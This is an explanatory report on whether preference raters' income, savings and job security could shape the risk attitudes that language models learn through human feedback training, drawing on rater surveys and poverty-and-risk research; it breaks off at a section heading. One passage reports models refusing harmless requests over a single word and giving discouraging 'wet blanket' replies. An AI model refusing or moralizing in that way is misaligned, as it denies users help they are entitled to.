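# Whether the economic circumstances of preference raters shift the risk attitudes models learn

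## How ratings train a model, and what a risk attitude is

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on human judgments of which of two answers is better. The people who make these judgments are called preference raters, and many are paid by the task. Money trouble or an insecure job may change how a person feels about risk. If those feelings affect the ratings, raters' economic circumstances could change how cautious a model becomes.

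Suppose a user tells a model that she has 6,000 euros in savings and a steady job, and asks whether to leave the job for a friend's start-up. The model produces two answers: A advises her to stay until she has saved more, and B encourages her to go and negotiate for shares. Both are polite, accurate and about equally long. A rater compares them and picks A. The user's question is realistic, as *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) includes users in its test set who ask whether to quit over unfair pay or a lack of prospects.

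### From one choice to a trained model

The preference data records a rater's choice as the user's question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Some developers also ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an eight-point scale in its early work, but Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers still reduced this scale to "chosen" or "rejected" before training. The data usually omits the rater's reasons too, so someone who picked A because it was clearer leaves the same record as someone who picked it because the thought of losing a salary frightened him.

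When several raters judge the same pair, the developer has to combine their choices. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical study of what raters are for, distinguishes a yes-or-no result, such as a majority vote, from a record of the share of raters on each side. Suppose seven of ten raters pick A, but one of the seven would have picked B if his rent had been paid. A wins the majority vote either way, but its recorded share would have been 60 percent instead of 70. In a closer vote, that one rater could change the majority.

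The developer next trains a reward model, a second model that learns from many such records to score answers as raters would. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. To train the chatbot, the developer has it produce answers, which the reward model scores. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model the developer started with. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If cautious career advice wins often enough in the ratings, the reward model may score it higher in general, and the chatbot may then offer it to users whose situations no rater saw.

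Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same data without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a fixed copy of the starting model as the baseline. Basic DPO gives every pair equal weight, as Lambert points out, so a near tie counts as much as an obvious win. It also acts only on the gap between the two answers, so the probability of both can fall if the rejected one falls further, and it is unclear which other answers then become more likely. Even so, Lambert considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the data and the starting model, which suggests that a slant in the ratings could affect the model under either method.

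Human raters now supply only part of the training signal. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the book, describes feedback written by AI models as the default. Price explains this, since a human comparison costs roughly 1 to 10 dollars or more and an AI one costs less than a cent. Anthropic also publishes a constitution, a long statement of how it wants Claude to behave, and Claude itself uses the document to rank possible responses for training. Still, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, and Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

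The balance between human and AI feedback in training current models is not public, so AI feedback dilutes any effect of raters' circumstances by an unknown amount. It may not remove the effect, because an AI judge trained on human ratings could pass on some of the raters' slant.

### Risk aversion, certainty equivalents and time discounting

Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. For example, a gamble with a 50 percent chance of 800 euros and a 50 percent chance of nothing has an average payoff of 400 euros. The sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble is her certainty equivalent. If it is 300 euros, she is risk averse, because she would give up 100 euros of average payoff to avoid the uncertainty. If it is 400 euros, she is risk neutral, and if it is 450, she is risk seeking.

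Economists usually model this with a utility function, which converts an amount of money into its worth to the person. Suppose she starts with nothing and her utility is the square root of the number of euros she ends up with. The gamble then has an average utility of 0.5 × √800, or about 14.14. A sure 200 euros has the same utility, so her certainty equivalent is 200 euros.

If she has 10,000 euros in savings, the same formula gives an average utility of 0.5 × (√10,800 + √10,000), or about 101.96, which matches sure wealth of about 10,396 euros. Her certainty equivalent for the same gamble is now about 396 euros, because her savings have changed while her taste for risk, as the formula describes it, has not. This is perhaps the simplest reason to expect circumstances to affect choices, but it is arithmetic rather than evidence, and it assumes that people consider their total wealth when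 they choose. Need can also make people more willing to gamble, when only a large win would cover the rent.

Time discounting is different from risk attitude and means valuing a reward less the later it comes. Someone who finds 100 euros today as good as 120 euros in a month values next month's euro at about 83 cents, even if she has no doubt that the money will arrive. The start-up question mixes risk and delay, because a salary is more certain than a payout on shares and also comes sooner. A rater who picks answer A may dislike the gamble or the wait, and a researcher cannot tell which from the rating alone.

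### Three kinds of caution in a model

"Caution" in a model can refer to its own choices between gambles, to the risks it advises other people to take, or to how harmful a request must seem before it refuses. Researchers measure these in quite different ways.

Researchers study models' choices between gambles using methods from experimental economics. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose among assets, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies). For example, the choice could be between a return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent and a return of 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. Under a common simple rule, a chooser values an asset at its expected return minus k times its variance. The two assets tie when k is about 2.3, and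 a more risk-averse chooser, with a higher k, takes the first. All twelve models were risk averse, to degrees that differed between companies.

Studies disagree on how far this amounts to a settled attitude. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), which used drone-navigation and investment tasks, describes the models' attitudes as stable and reproducible. Buchanan and Foster found that the models ranked assets consistently, but that moving an option within the menu or adding a plainly worse third option could change the strength of the preference. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that standard utility formulas fit instruction-tuned models (trained on examples of good answers) better than models that had gone through RLHF, whose choices were often more complex or inconsistent. A single risk-aversion number may therefore be a poor description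 of the models that raters help to train.

The start-up question concerns advice, where someone else bears the risk. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 240 medical, financial, career and legal decisions. They expressed the same odds either as a chance of success or as a chance of failure, and each model had to recommend yes, no or uncertain. The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4 percent of cases. Most often a model went from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording, and hardly any of the changes were between yes and no. Detecting the influence of raters on advice therefore requires holding the wording fixed.

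A developer can move the line between helping and refusing by changing its rules. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) built test conversations from 65 court cases about people who gave legal advice without a licence. Anthropic's 2023 constitution steered its models away from specific legal advice and towards suggesting a lawyer. The January 2026 version dropped that restriction. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released before it, and more often in 60 of the 65 cases. The two models probably differ in size and design too, so the new rule may not account for the whole gap. Still, raters' economic circumstances seem unlikely to have an effect that large.

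This kind of caution can also go too far. *Position* (2025), which argues against over-cautious health answers, cites work in which models refused harmless requests because of a single word, such as "kill" in "how to kill a process", a question about stopping a computer program. Anthropic tracks such over-refusal separately from what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing in tone. A wet-blanket reply to the start-up question would give cautious advice without refusing to answer.

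The three kinds of caution need not move together. A model could choose the safer asset, urge a user to join the start-up and refuse to explain how fireworks work. Evidence on all three in the same model is scarce, but even closely related measures can diverge. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) directly altered the internal activity of four small models, a technique called activation steering. When they steered with descriptions of a risk-taking personality, the models' answers to questionnaires about themselves shifted clearly in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but their behaviour in two gambling tasks, one with cards and one with balloons, shifted clearly in none of 40. Steering with the models' own past choices did change their gambling, but only 7 percent of the effect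 carried over from one task to the other. The experiment did not involve training on ratings or cover advice or refusal, but it gives a reason not to infer one kind of caution from another.

### The three links

The claim that raters' economic circumstances shape a model's risk attitude depends on three steps. Circumstances must change a person's choices, those choices must enter the ratings, and the ratings must change the model. No published study appears to have varied raters' economic circumstances and then measured the trained model's risk attitude, so the claim has to rest on separate evidence for each step.

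The link from circumstances to choices would not hold if people with and without money trouble made the same choices. It would also fail in practice if hardship made some raters bolder and others more timid, leaving the average risk attitude of the rater pool (everyone whose judgments enter a dataset) unchanged.

People's own choices about risk may not carry over to their ratings. A rater is judging advice to a stranger, not risking his own savings, and he usually works under instructions. If those instructions determine the rating, his own circumstances can't affect it. Coyne compares two early projects that differed sharply in how much they left to raters' judgment. In 2022, OpenAI researchers working on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and when selecting raters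 they counted it against candidates who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers, in the same year, mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement.

The second dataset probably reflects more of the rater's own attitude, but the first leaves room for it too. Coyne observes that an instruction to check whether answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" does not specify whose standard to apply, and in the start-up case both answers could pass all three tests. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the same course, lists whether raters follow instructions or their own values as one of the open questions.

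Raters' risk attitudes would not carry over to the model if few comparisons involved risk, or if AI feedback and written rules outweighed the human ratings. The model might also learn features that accompany caution, such as longer answers with more warnings, without changing the substance of its advice. Outsiders can rarely check, and Lambert calls the connection between data and behaviour largely unaudited because companies do not open their training to inspection.

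"Economic circumstances" also needs dividing, because studies measure different things under that heading. Low income means earning little, usually over a year. Financial scarcity means having too little money for present needs, whatever the yearly income. A teacher on a decent salary can face it in the last week of the month, after the boiler has failed. Precarity means insecure or unpredictable work and income. A pensioner with a small guaranteed pension has a low income but no precarity. A rater who earns well by local standards but does not know whether there will be any tasks next week has precarity without low income, and a survey that compares rich and poor households by yearly income may reveal very little about him.

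## Who rates AI answers and what they earn

The best public descriptions of raters date from 2020 to 2022, when developers still wrote research papers about how they trained their models. Those papers cover a few hundred raters in all and include much better information about their schooling than about their finances. Later documents contain far less, so any description of today's raters has to rely partly on labour-market studies of people who do similar work.

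### Raters in the early research papers

OpenAI found about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies labelled data. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Of the respondents, about three quarters were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. By nationality, about four were Filipino (22 percent), four Bangladeshi (22 percent) and three American (17 percent).

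The published results omit income, savings and weekly hours. They give nationality rather than residence, and a Filipino rater's pay buys much more in Manila than in Los Angeles. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of developers' documents, places 53 percent of these raters in Southeast Asia, but that is the share who described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian.

When OpenAI asked raters whether their pay was fair, seventeen agreed that it was and two were neutral. This suggests they didn't feel badly treated, but it is weak evidence about their finances. A graduate in Dhaka may call a rate fair because other local jobs pay less, and still not know whether the work will last another month.

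Two years earlier, 21 OpenAI raters had answered a similar survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Those raters were more likely to be White and American, so one company's rater pool can apparently change a good deal in two years.

The American raters for Anthropic's first assistant dataset worked in two groups, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). About 30 "select" workers regularly received high-priority tasks and talked with the researchers every day in a shared chat. A larger group worked less regularly and mainly did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful answers. Of the 28 select workers who answered the survey, 68 percent were White and more than 70 percent had degrees. Summaries often apply these figures to all the raters, but of the 115 people in the larger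 group who answered, 82 percent were White and 64 percent had degrees. Anthropic published figures on age, gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity, education and disability for both groups, but again none on income, savings or hours.

Anthropic published some pay rates in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, received $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Anthropic found that they could finish at least two sets an hour, and so earn at least $15 to $19 an hour. California's minimum wage was then $15 an hour. Freelancers from Upwork received $20 an hour.

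Workers paid by the task, unlike those paid by the hour, risk earning nothing for time lost to software faults or spent looking for the next task. Anthropic often paid bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who ran into technical problems, which covered part of that risk.

Pay arrangements also affected whose judgments entered the data. The select group was split about evenly between Mechanical Turk and Upwork, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85 percent of its comparisons in a given week. They tended to take on more work, and payment by the task rewarded speed. Similarly, about 50 of the 324 red-teaming workers produced about 80 percent of the attacks.

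A survey that counts every worker once can misrepresent who produced a dataset. If the workers who most need money take the most tasks, the data will contain more of their judgments than a head count suggests. Neither Anthropic paper includes the income figures needed to check this.

Anthropic kept the survey answers anonymous, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* notes that this prevented the researchers from connecting workers' backgrounds with their attacks. Adding a question about savings would therefore not have shown whether raters with savings choose differently. To learn that, a developer has to link each rater's circumstances to their ratings, with privacy safeguards.

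### What developers publish now

Chalkidis read the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. He graded how fully the documents answered ten questions about training on human feedback, including one about how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters. Almost all the information on raters came from 2022 and 2023. He found nothing further about raters for GPT-4 and its successors.

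As preference datasets grew, developers published less about the raters. Anthropic's 2022 release contained about 160,000 comparisons. Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2 in 2023 but published neither the number of raters nor their demographics.

Commercial secrecy is one explanation. Chalkidis also suggests that developers have turned their attention to reasoning and other new abilities, and that AI feedback has replaced much of the human feedback. A company that uses fewer human ratings has less to describe, so when a company doesn't mention its raters, an outsider can't tell whether it has stopped using them or just stopped writing about them.

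Anthropic still uses crowd workers. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and has two sentences about them. Anthropic finds these workers through data-work platforms to select preferred answers, evaluate safety and test models adversarially. It works only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation". The passage doesn't give the number of workers, their countries or their pay rates, and it doesn't define "fair". Workers' financial positions would differ considerably depending on whether "fair" meant a local minimum wage, a local living wage or a standard rate for all countries.

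Academic research also has gaps in its data on raters. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) cites 2018 statistics for Mechanical Turk as a whole in place of its own raters' demographics, which were not collected. Those statistics put 75 percent of workers in the United States and 16 percent in India, and cover sex, decade of birth and marital status, but not income. Platform-wide averages are also a weak guide to the people who accepted a particular task.

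Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap with public data. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and a description of how the developer collected it.

### Three pools of workers

The labour market for raters has at least three parts, and pay differs so much between them that almost no rater earns close to the average.

The first group is people in lower-income countries who work through task platforms or for outsourcing firms. For *Data Work in Egypt* (2025), Raymond, Neveux and colleagues surveyed Egyptians on two platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker, between May and September 2024, and received 639 complete questionnaires. Respondents worked roughly 12 hours a week on platforms and earned an average of $1.22 an hour and about $59 a month. Almost half had earned less than $30 in the previous month, while about 4 percent had earned more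 than $300.

For comparison, Raymond and colleagues cite a 2018 report by the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. The 3,500 platform workers it covered, in 75 countries including Egypt, earned an average of $4.43 an hour. The gap suggests that Egyptian rates are low even for this kind of work, but it does not show that pay has fallen, because the 2018 figure is older and mixes countries with very different prices.

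Chalkidis cites press reports since 2023 that companies have outsourced alignment work around the world, mainly to lower-income countries. Employees of outsourcing firms who have fixed shifts and a monthly wage could have a much steadier income than platform workers, even if they earn no more per hour.

The second pool is people in rich countries who do online tasks or belong to survey panels. Anthropic's workers in 2022, for example, earned 15 to 20 dollars an hour, which was 12 to 16 times the Egyptian average before adjusting for prices. Circumstances within this pool probably vary widely. One person may compare answers for an hour after a salaried job, while another relies on such tasks to pay the rent. Both would earn the same rate, and data on age and education would not distinguish them.

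The third pool is specialists, such as programmers and mathematicians, who can judge answers that a general crowd worker cannot. Lambert reports that developers have to book work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead because demand is high. This gives specialists some bargaining power, although a typical preference-data contract might last only six weeks. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000.

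Lambert's contract price of 1 to 10 dollars or more per comparison gives some idea of how widely raters' pay varies. If a routine comparison costs 1 dollar and takes five minutes, the developer pays 12 dollars per hour of work. If a specialist's comparison costs 10 dollars and takes ten minutes, the developer pays 60 dollars per hour. The times are assumptions, and the worker receives less than either amount because the vendor keeps a share.

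### Who ranks answers and who labels harm

In 2022, outsiders could still tell which workers did some of the tasks. OpenAI's international contractors ranked answers by quality and also marked whether each one gave harmful advice, contained violence or denigrated a protected group. Anthropic gave most of its red-teaming to the larger American group. These workers chose the more harmful of two answers, and Anthropic used their choices to train a model that scored harmlessness. Google also used American crowd workers for safety labelling, and *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on one of its early dialogue models, reports their demographics.

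For current models, it is mostly unknown which people do which kind of rating work. Anthropic lists preference selection and safety evaluation together but doesn't say whether the same people do both or where they live. Lambert writes that "professional workforces" produce the data for the most popular models, a term that could mean specialists, full-time raters at an outsourcing firm, or both.

The Egyptian survey does not settle the matter either, because Raymond and colleagues do not report how many of the platform workers compare chatbot answers. The workers label images and text, transcribe recordings, evaluate advertisements and test apps, and some are paid to like videos. The survey's pay figures therefore describe a pool from which raters may come, not the wages of the people who trained a particular model.

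The division of tasks among raters matters for risk attitudes because people who compare career advice or label harm often have to decide how much risk a user should take, while a mathematician checking a proof rarely does. A developer could therefore spend most of its budget on well-paid specialists and still get most of its judgments about risk from people who earn much less.

### Why the pay rate is not enough

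Even a complete list of hourly rates would leave out much of what could affect a rater's attitude to risk. In Egypt, the average platform worker earned 1.22 dollars an hour, about a fifth more than the national average of 1.01 dollars given by Raymond and colleagues. But there was too little of this work to live on. The average worker made 59 dollars a month from it, while the minimum wage was about 147 dollars a month.

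Whether that is a hardship depends on the worker's other income. Nearly half of the respondents had another job, and almost two thirds of those jobs were full-time. Yet three quarters needed the platform money to pay their bills, including some who had another job. 47 percent lived in households with a total income below about 169 dollars a month.

Earnings can also vary widely from month to month. Raymond and colleagues measured this variation over three months with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a person's earnings divided by the average. Monthly earnings of 55, 60 and 65 dollars give a coefficient below 10 percent, while earnings of 0, 20 and 160 dollars, which have the same average, give one above 100 percent. More respondents fell in the most volatile category, above 100 percent, than in any other. The calculation counts months with no reported earnings as zero,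 so missing answers may have made earnings look more volatile than they were.

Late payment can worsen workers' financial scarcity. One focus-group participant described a platform that held earnings for 39 days before sending them to a payment service, followed by a further wait until the start of the next month. During such a delay, a worker can have no money for groceries even though she is owed wages.

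How much this hurts raters depends on their savings. A rater with six months of expenses saved can get through a month without work, while one with nothing saved has to borrow or take whatever task appears. The Egyptian report gives household income but not savings, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's early surveys covered savings.

The same person can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. A software engineer in Warsaw may rate code for 60 dollars an hour on a six-week contract, with her savings spent on a flat and no work lined up afterwards. Sorting raters into economic strata, meaning groups with similar income, savings and job security, would put her far from a clerk with a permanent job and a modest salary, but the strata would not form a single scale from poor to rich.

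Developers did record education, but it is a poor guide to workers' economic circumstances. About 70 percent of the Egyptian workers had at least a bachelor's degree, almost the same share as among Anthropic's select workers. Yet the Egyptian workers' average pay was less than a tenth of what Anthropic's American crowd workers received.

Raters may be poor for one dataset and comfortable professionals for the next, even at the same company, so neither can be assumed for every model. Checking requires data on raters' incomes, savings and job security, weighted by how many judgments each person supplied. Developers have seldom recorded this data, let alone published it.

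## Income and risk-taking in surveys and panels

Social scientists have two opposing accounts of how poverty affects risk-taking. On the buffer account, people with little money avoid risk because they have nothing to absorb a loss. On the little-to-lose account, people in serious trouble gamble because a loss can hardly make things worse.

Each account fits some behaviour. In *The desperation threshold*, a doctoral thesis on decisions in poverty, Du Buisson de Courson (2026) cites data on 17,000 Swedes showing that those with fewer resources were less likely to hold shares, even after allowing for the total amount they invested. But American state lotteries, which pay back only about 70 cents per dollar, sell best in poor areas. Adults in the poorest 1 percent of zip codes spend an average of $600 a year on tickets, compared with $150 in the richest 1 percent.

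Raters who are short of money would lean towards the cautious answer in the start-up example if only the buffer account were right, and towards the bold one if only the little-to-lose account were right. If each account is right about different people, these raters could simply disagree with one another more than better-off raters do.

### The desperation threshold model

In the review article *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026) argue that both accounts can be right. Their desperation threshold model starts from the fact that some basic needs are either met or unmet. A tenant who pays 90 percent of her rent can still lose her home. Money therefore matters most around the level that just covers such needs. Far below that level, 50 euros more or less makes little difference, because she cannot cover the rent either way.

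Du Buisson de Courson (the same person as the review's first author) writes one version of the model as a utility function:

U(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) + x/50, where the second term counts only when x is above 0.

Here x is a person's resources measured from the threshold, so 0 means she can just cover her basic needs. The first term rises from almost 0 to almost 1 along an S-shaped curve, which is steepest at the threshold. The second term adds a small, steady benefit for each unit above it. Below the threshold, the curve steepens as resources rise. A gain there adds more utility than an equal loss removes, so gambling makes sense. Just above the threshold, the curve flattens, and a loss outweighs an equal gain.

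Suppose one unit is 100 euros, which roughly reproduces the switching point given in the thesis. Three people can choose between a sure sum and a 50 percent chance of 800 euros.

| Position | Utility of a sure 400 euros | Average utility of the gamble | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 euros below the threshold | 0.12 | 0.46 | about 585 euros |
| 100 euros above it | 1.09 | 0.97 | about 141 euros |
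| 2,000 euros above it | 1.48 | 1.48 | 400 euros |

The first person would turn down even a sure 500 euros because it would leave her 100 euros below the threshold, while winning the gamble would put her 200 euros above it. The second would settle for 150 euros because a modest sum takes her most of the way to safety. The third is so far from financial trouble that she only compares average payoffs.

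In this model, a person who is short of money switches to risk-taking only when the shortfall is large enough, which for this gamble means about 400 euros below the threshold. Someone 200 euros below it has a certainty equivalent of only about 245 euros, because a sure 200 would already close the gap. Du Buisson de Courson points out that only the person's need changes, while her taste for risk stays the same. Under the square-root formula used earlier, by contrast, having less money always made people more cautious.

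Laboratory games support the model's logic. In one that Du Buisson de Courson describes, 115 Canadian students gathered virtual apples and had to reach a minimum to earn two dollars. They chose trees with a variable yield more often when trees with a steady yield were less likely to get them to the minimum. Such games show that people can adjust to a threshold that an experimenter sets, but they are much weaker evidence that people have such thresholds in daily life.

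### A year of answers from France and the UK

In *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025) looked for the pattern outside the laboratory, using monthly surveys of 472 adults in France and the UK. The surveys ran from September 2022 to August 2023, and participants completed about ten of the twelve on average. Participants came from online platforms, and people on low incomes were overrepresented, so the panel may resemble the crowd workers who rate AI answers in rich countries more than it resembles the general public.

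Each month, participants made seven hypothetical choices between a 50 percent chance of 800 euros and a sure sum, which rose from 100 to 700 euros in steps of 100. A risk-neutral person would take the gamble three times and find the two options equally good when the sure sum was 400 euros. Participants took the gamble 2.31 times on average.

The researchers measured resources in two ways. The objective measure compared household income with that month's spending on housing, water, energy and local taxes. For the subjective measure, participants estimated their own risk of becoming destitute, losing a suitable home and losing suitable work, so it partly measures precarity, which household income can miss. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.27.

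Risk-taking followed the predicted V-shape on the subjective measure. The researchers fitted two straight lines that met wherever the fit was best, and only 3.9 percent of answers lay below the meeting point. Above it, people who felt more secure gambled slightly more, by about 0.09 gambles out of seven for each standard deviation of subjective resources. Below it, each standard deviation decrease went with about 1.7 more gambles. The 1.7 estimate is based on fewer than 200 answers, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 3.1 gambles. A meeting point with 11 percent of answers below it fitted almost as well, but the slope below that point was less than a third as steep.

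On the objective measure, risk-taking rose slightly with resources over nearly the whole range, and there was no good evidence of a reversal at the bottom. Smooth curves did not fit significantly better than a straight line on either measure. So the V-shape depends on one measure of resources and one statistical method, although the researchers had preregistered both.

de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle suggest that people's own estimates may have been the better measure, because they can take savings and expected bills into account. That is plausible, but it has a drawback that they acknowledge. Someone who is panicking for an unrelated reason might both report a bleak financial outlook and choose to gamble.

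The evidence that people with few resources differ more among themselves is much stronger. The next table compares answers from people at the two ends of each measure.

| Answers | Average gambles taken, out of 7 | Variance | Took none | Took more than 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.31 | 2.57 | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| Lowest 5%, objective resources | 1.94 | 3.51 | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Lowest 5%, subjective resources | 2.29 | 3.72 | 23.7% | 12.0% |
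| Top 5%, objective resources | 2.47 | 2.11 | 10.4% | 6.2% |
| Top 5%, subjective resources | 2.32 | 2.09 | 15.5% | 4.7% |

People who felt least secure took almost the same number of gambles on average as everyone else. But they were twice as likely to take more than four, which means preferring the gamble to a sure sum larger than its average payoff. They were also more likely to take none, which means preferring a sure 100 euros to a 50% chance of 800. A developer who compared only the average risk attitudes of secure and insecure raters could miss a difference like this. On the objective measure, the average did fall by 0.37 gambles, mainly because over a third of the answers in the lowest group accepted no gambles.

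The percentages are shares of monthly answers, not of participants. The 12 percent in the lowest subjective group is about 29 answers, so a few participants who gambled month after month could account for much of it.

The pattern was clearer for time discounting. Participants also chose between 100 euros now and a larger sum in 90 days. In the full sample, 13.5 percent chose the immediate money every time, compared with about 30 percent in the lowest group on either measure. Raters in financial trouble might therefore differ from others more consistently in their patience than in their attitude to risk. In the start-up example, that impatience could be mistaken for caution.

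These findings don't establish that poverty caused the choices, because reckless people can lose their money and very cautious people can pass up good opportunities, which would leave both types among the poor. But participants' risk-taking was only moderately stable from month to month, so a fixed personality trait can't fully explain it. An earlier analysis of the same panel, which Du Buisson de Courson cites, followed individuals over time and found that they tended to take less risk when their objective resources fell, consistent with the buffer account. Studies of paydays and cash grants are a stronger test of causation.

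### How common is desperate risk-taking?

*Living on the Edge* (Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues, 2026) examines people's own experience most directly, through a survey of 300 people in Britain and interviews with 14 people on very low incomes in France. Most people just above the threshold put safety first. Risky or antisocial acts, such as cheating or stealing, appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship without outside support.

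Participants in financial difficulty often turned to other people or institutions for help. Two raters with the same income and no savings could therefore be in very different positions if only one had a brother who would lend her the rent. They would still fall in the same economic stratum if raters were classified by income and savings alone.

Fourteen interviews are too few to give a reliable frequency, and people may not admit to stealing. Still, the interviews and the panel both suggest that people in rich countries are more often on the cautious side of the threshold. The position of raters in poorer countries is less clear. Three quarters of the Egyptian platform workers described earlier needed that income to pay their bills, so they could be just above or just below their thresholds.

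In most datasets nobody knows in advance where the model's threshold lies, so a researcher could reconcile the model with risk-taking that rises with income, falls with it or does both. Du Buisson de Courson replies that some results would still count against the model, such as no relationship between income and risk-taking, or risk-taking that peaks at middle incomes. The thesis version of the review also warns that its informal search for evidence probably favoured studies that fit the model.

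### Richer and poorer people in the same country

Large surveys in rich countries mostly favour the buffer account, but the relationship is weak. In *Individual risk attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) analysed how about 22,000 adults in Germany rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The ratings correlated at 0.20 with the logarithm of household income, so income accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in a simple comparison. Du Buisson de Courson lists Guiso and Paiella (2008) among the other studies in which people with less income or wealth took fewer risks.

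Dohmen and colleagues advise against reading the link with income as cause and effect, since people who take risks may earn more as a result. The correlation with household wealth was only 0.06, which is also a reason for doubt. If people take risks because they can absorb losses, savings should matter at least as much as income. Vieider, Martinsson and colleagues (2018), in *Risk preferences and development revisited*, similarly found that Vietnamese farmers with higher incomes were less risk averse, but found no link with wealth. Wealth may be a poor measure of the ability to absorb losses when it consists of a house or a field that the owner can't easily sell.

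Du Buisson de Courson reports that Barsky and colleagues (1997) found something closer to the V-shaped pattern when they asked roughly 11,000 older Americans about hypothetical gambles with their lifetime income. The poorest and richest fifths were the most willing to gamble, whether ranked by income or by wealth. But the poorest fifth is about five times the share of people below the turning point in the French and British panel. Either many more of the Americans were desperate, or something other than a threshold produced the pattern.

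Results from poor farming communities are mixed. Some researchers found no link between wealth and risk-taking, while a study in Ethiopia found that households with more cash took more risk. In the studies that Du Buisson de Courson reviews, the poorest and richest of 206 Indian farmers were the most willing to gamble. Among 340 people in rural Madagascar, those without a secure supply of food took more risk than those with one. The stakes also differed, since the Indian farmers considered large hypothetical changes in their cotton yield, while the Madagascans played for up to a day's wages.

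### The risk-income paradox

Poverty does not seem to simply make people cautious, since people in poorer countries report more tolerance for risk on average. *Growth, entrepreneurship, and risk-tolerance* (Bouchouicha and Vieider, 2019) used survey answers from 107,000 people in 78 countries, who said how much they resembled a person for whom "adventure and taking risks are important". Within countries, people with higher incomes were more tolerant of risk. Between countries, average risk tolerance fell as income per head rose, with a correlation of −0.34. Bouchouicha and Vieider call this combination a risk-income paradox.

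Both effects are small. People whose income was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.07 standard deviations higher on risk tolerance. In the regression across countries, a country with ten times the income per head scored about 0.26 standard deviations lower. On these figures, a developer who recruited poorer raters in the same country would get slightly more cautious people, while one who moved the work to a much poorer country would get slightly bolder ones.

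Paid experiments show the same pattern as the survey question about adventure, which may not measure what people do with money. In *All over the map*, l'Haridon and Vieider (2019) measured the choices of 2,939 people in 30 countries and found that those in poorer countries were substantially more tolerant of risk. Earlier comparisons mostly used students, who in a poor country may come from unusually well-off families.

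To check whether that explained the result, *Measuring risk preferences in rural Ethiopia* (Vieider, Beyene and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 504 heads of household, most of them farmers. Interviewers used banknotes and coloured balls to illustrate gambles for 40 birr, worth about six dollars at Ethiopian prices. Participants were more willing to gamble than typical students in Western countries. Yet among them, those with more land were more willing to gamble, so the paradox appeared here too. The study measured each participant's certainty equivalent, the sure amount they valued as much as the gamble. For a gamble with even odds and an average payoff of 20 birr, one standard deviation more land (about 1.6 hectares) raised this amount by about 1.1 birr.

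The gap between countries may have little to do with anyone's present finances. Bouchouicha and Vieider test one theory, that risk-tolerant people in poor economies had more surviving children and passed the trait on by upbringing or genes, but were the first to have fewer children as countries grew rich. The survey data partly fit this theory, since risk-tolerant people have fewer children than others mainly in rich countries. If the theory is right, doubling the pay of raters in a poor country would not make their risk attitudes resemble those of raters in a rich one.

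*Inequality and Risk Preference* (2024), a study of 76 countries, reports that people are more willing to take risks where incomes are more unequal, and suggests that comparing themselves with richer people makes them more willing to gamble. A rater's attitude to risk could then depend on how her income compares with her neighbours' as well as on whether she can pay the rent.

Nationality is a poor guide to an individual rater's preferences. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries for *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* and found that preferences, including those about risk, varied even more within countries than between them.

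### When careless answers look like caution

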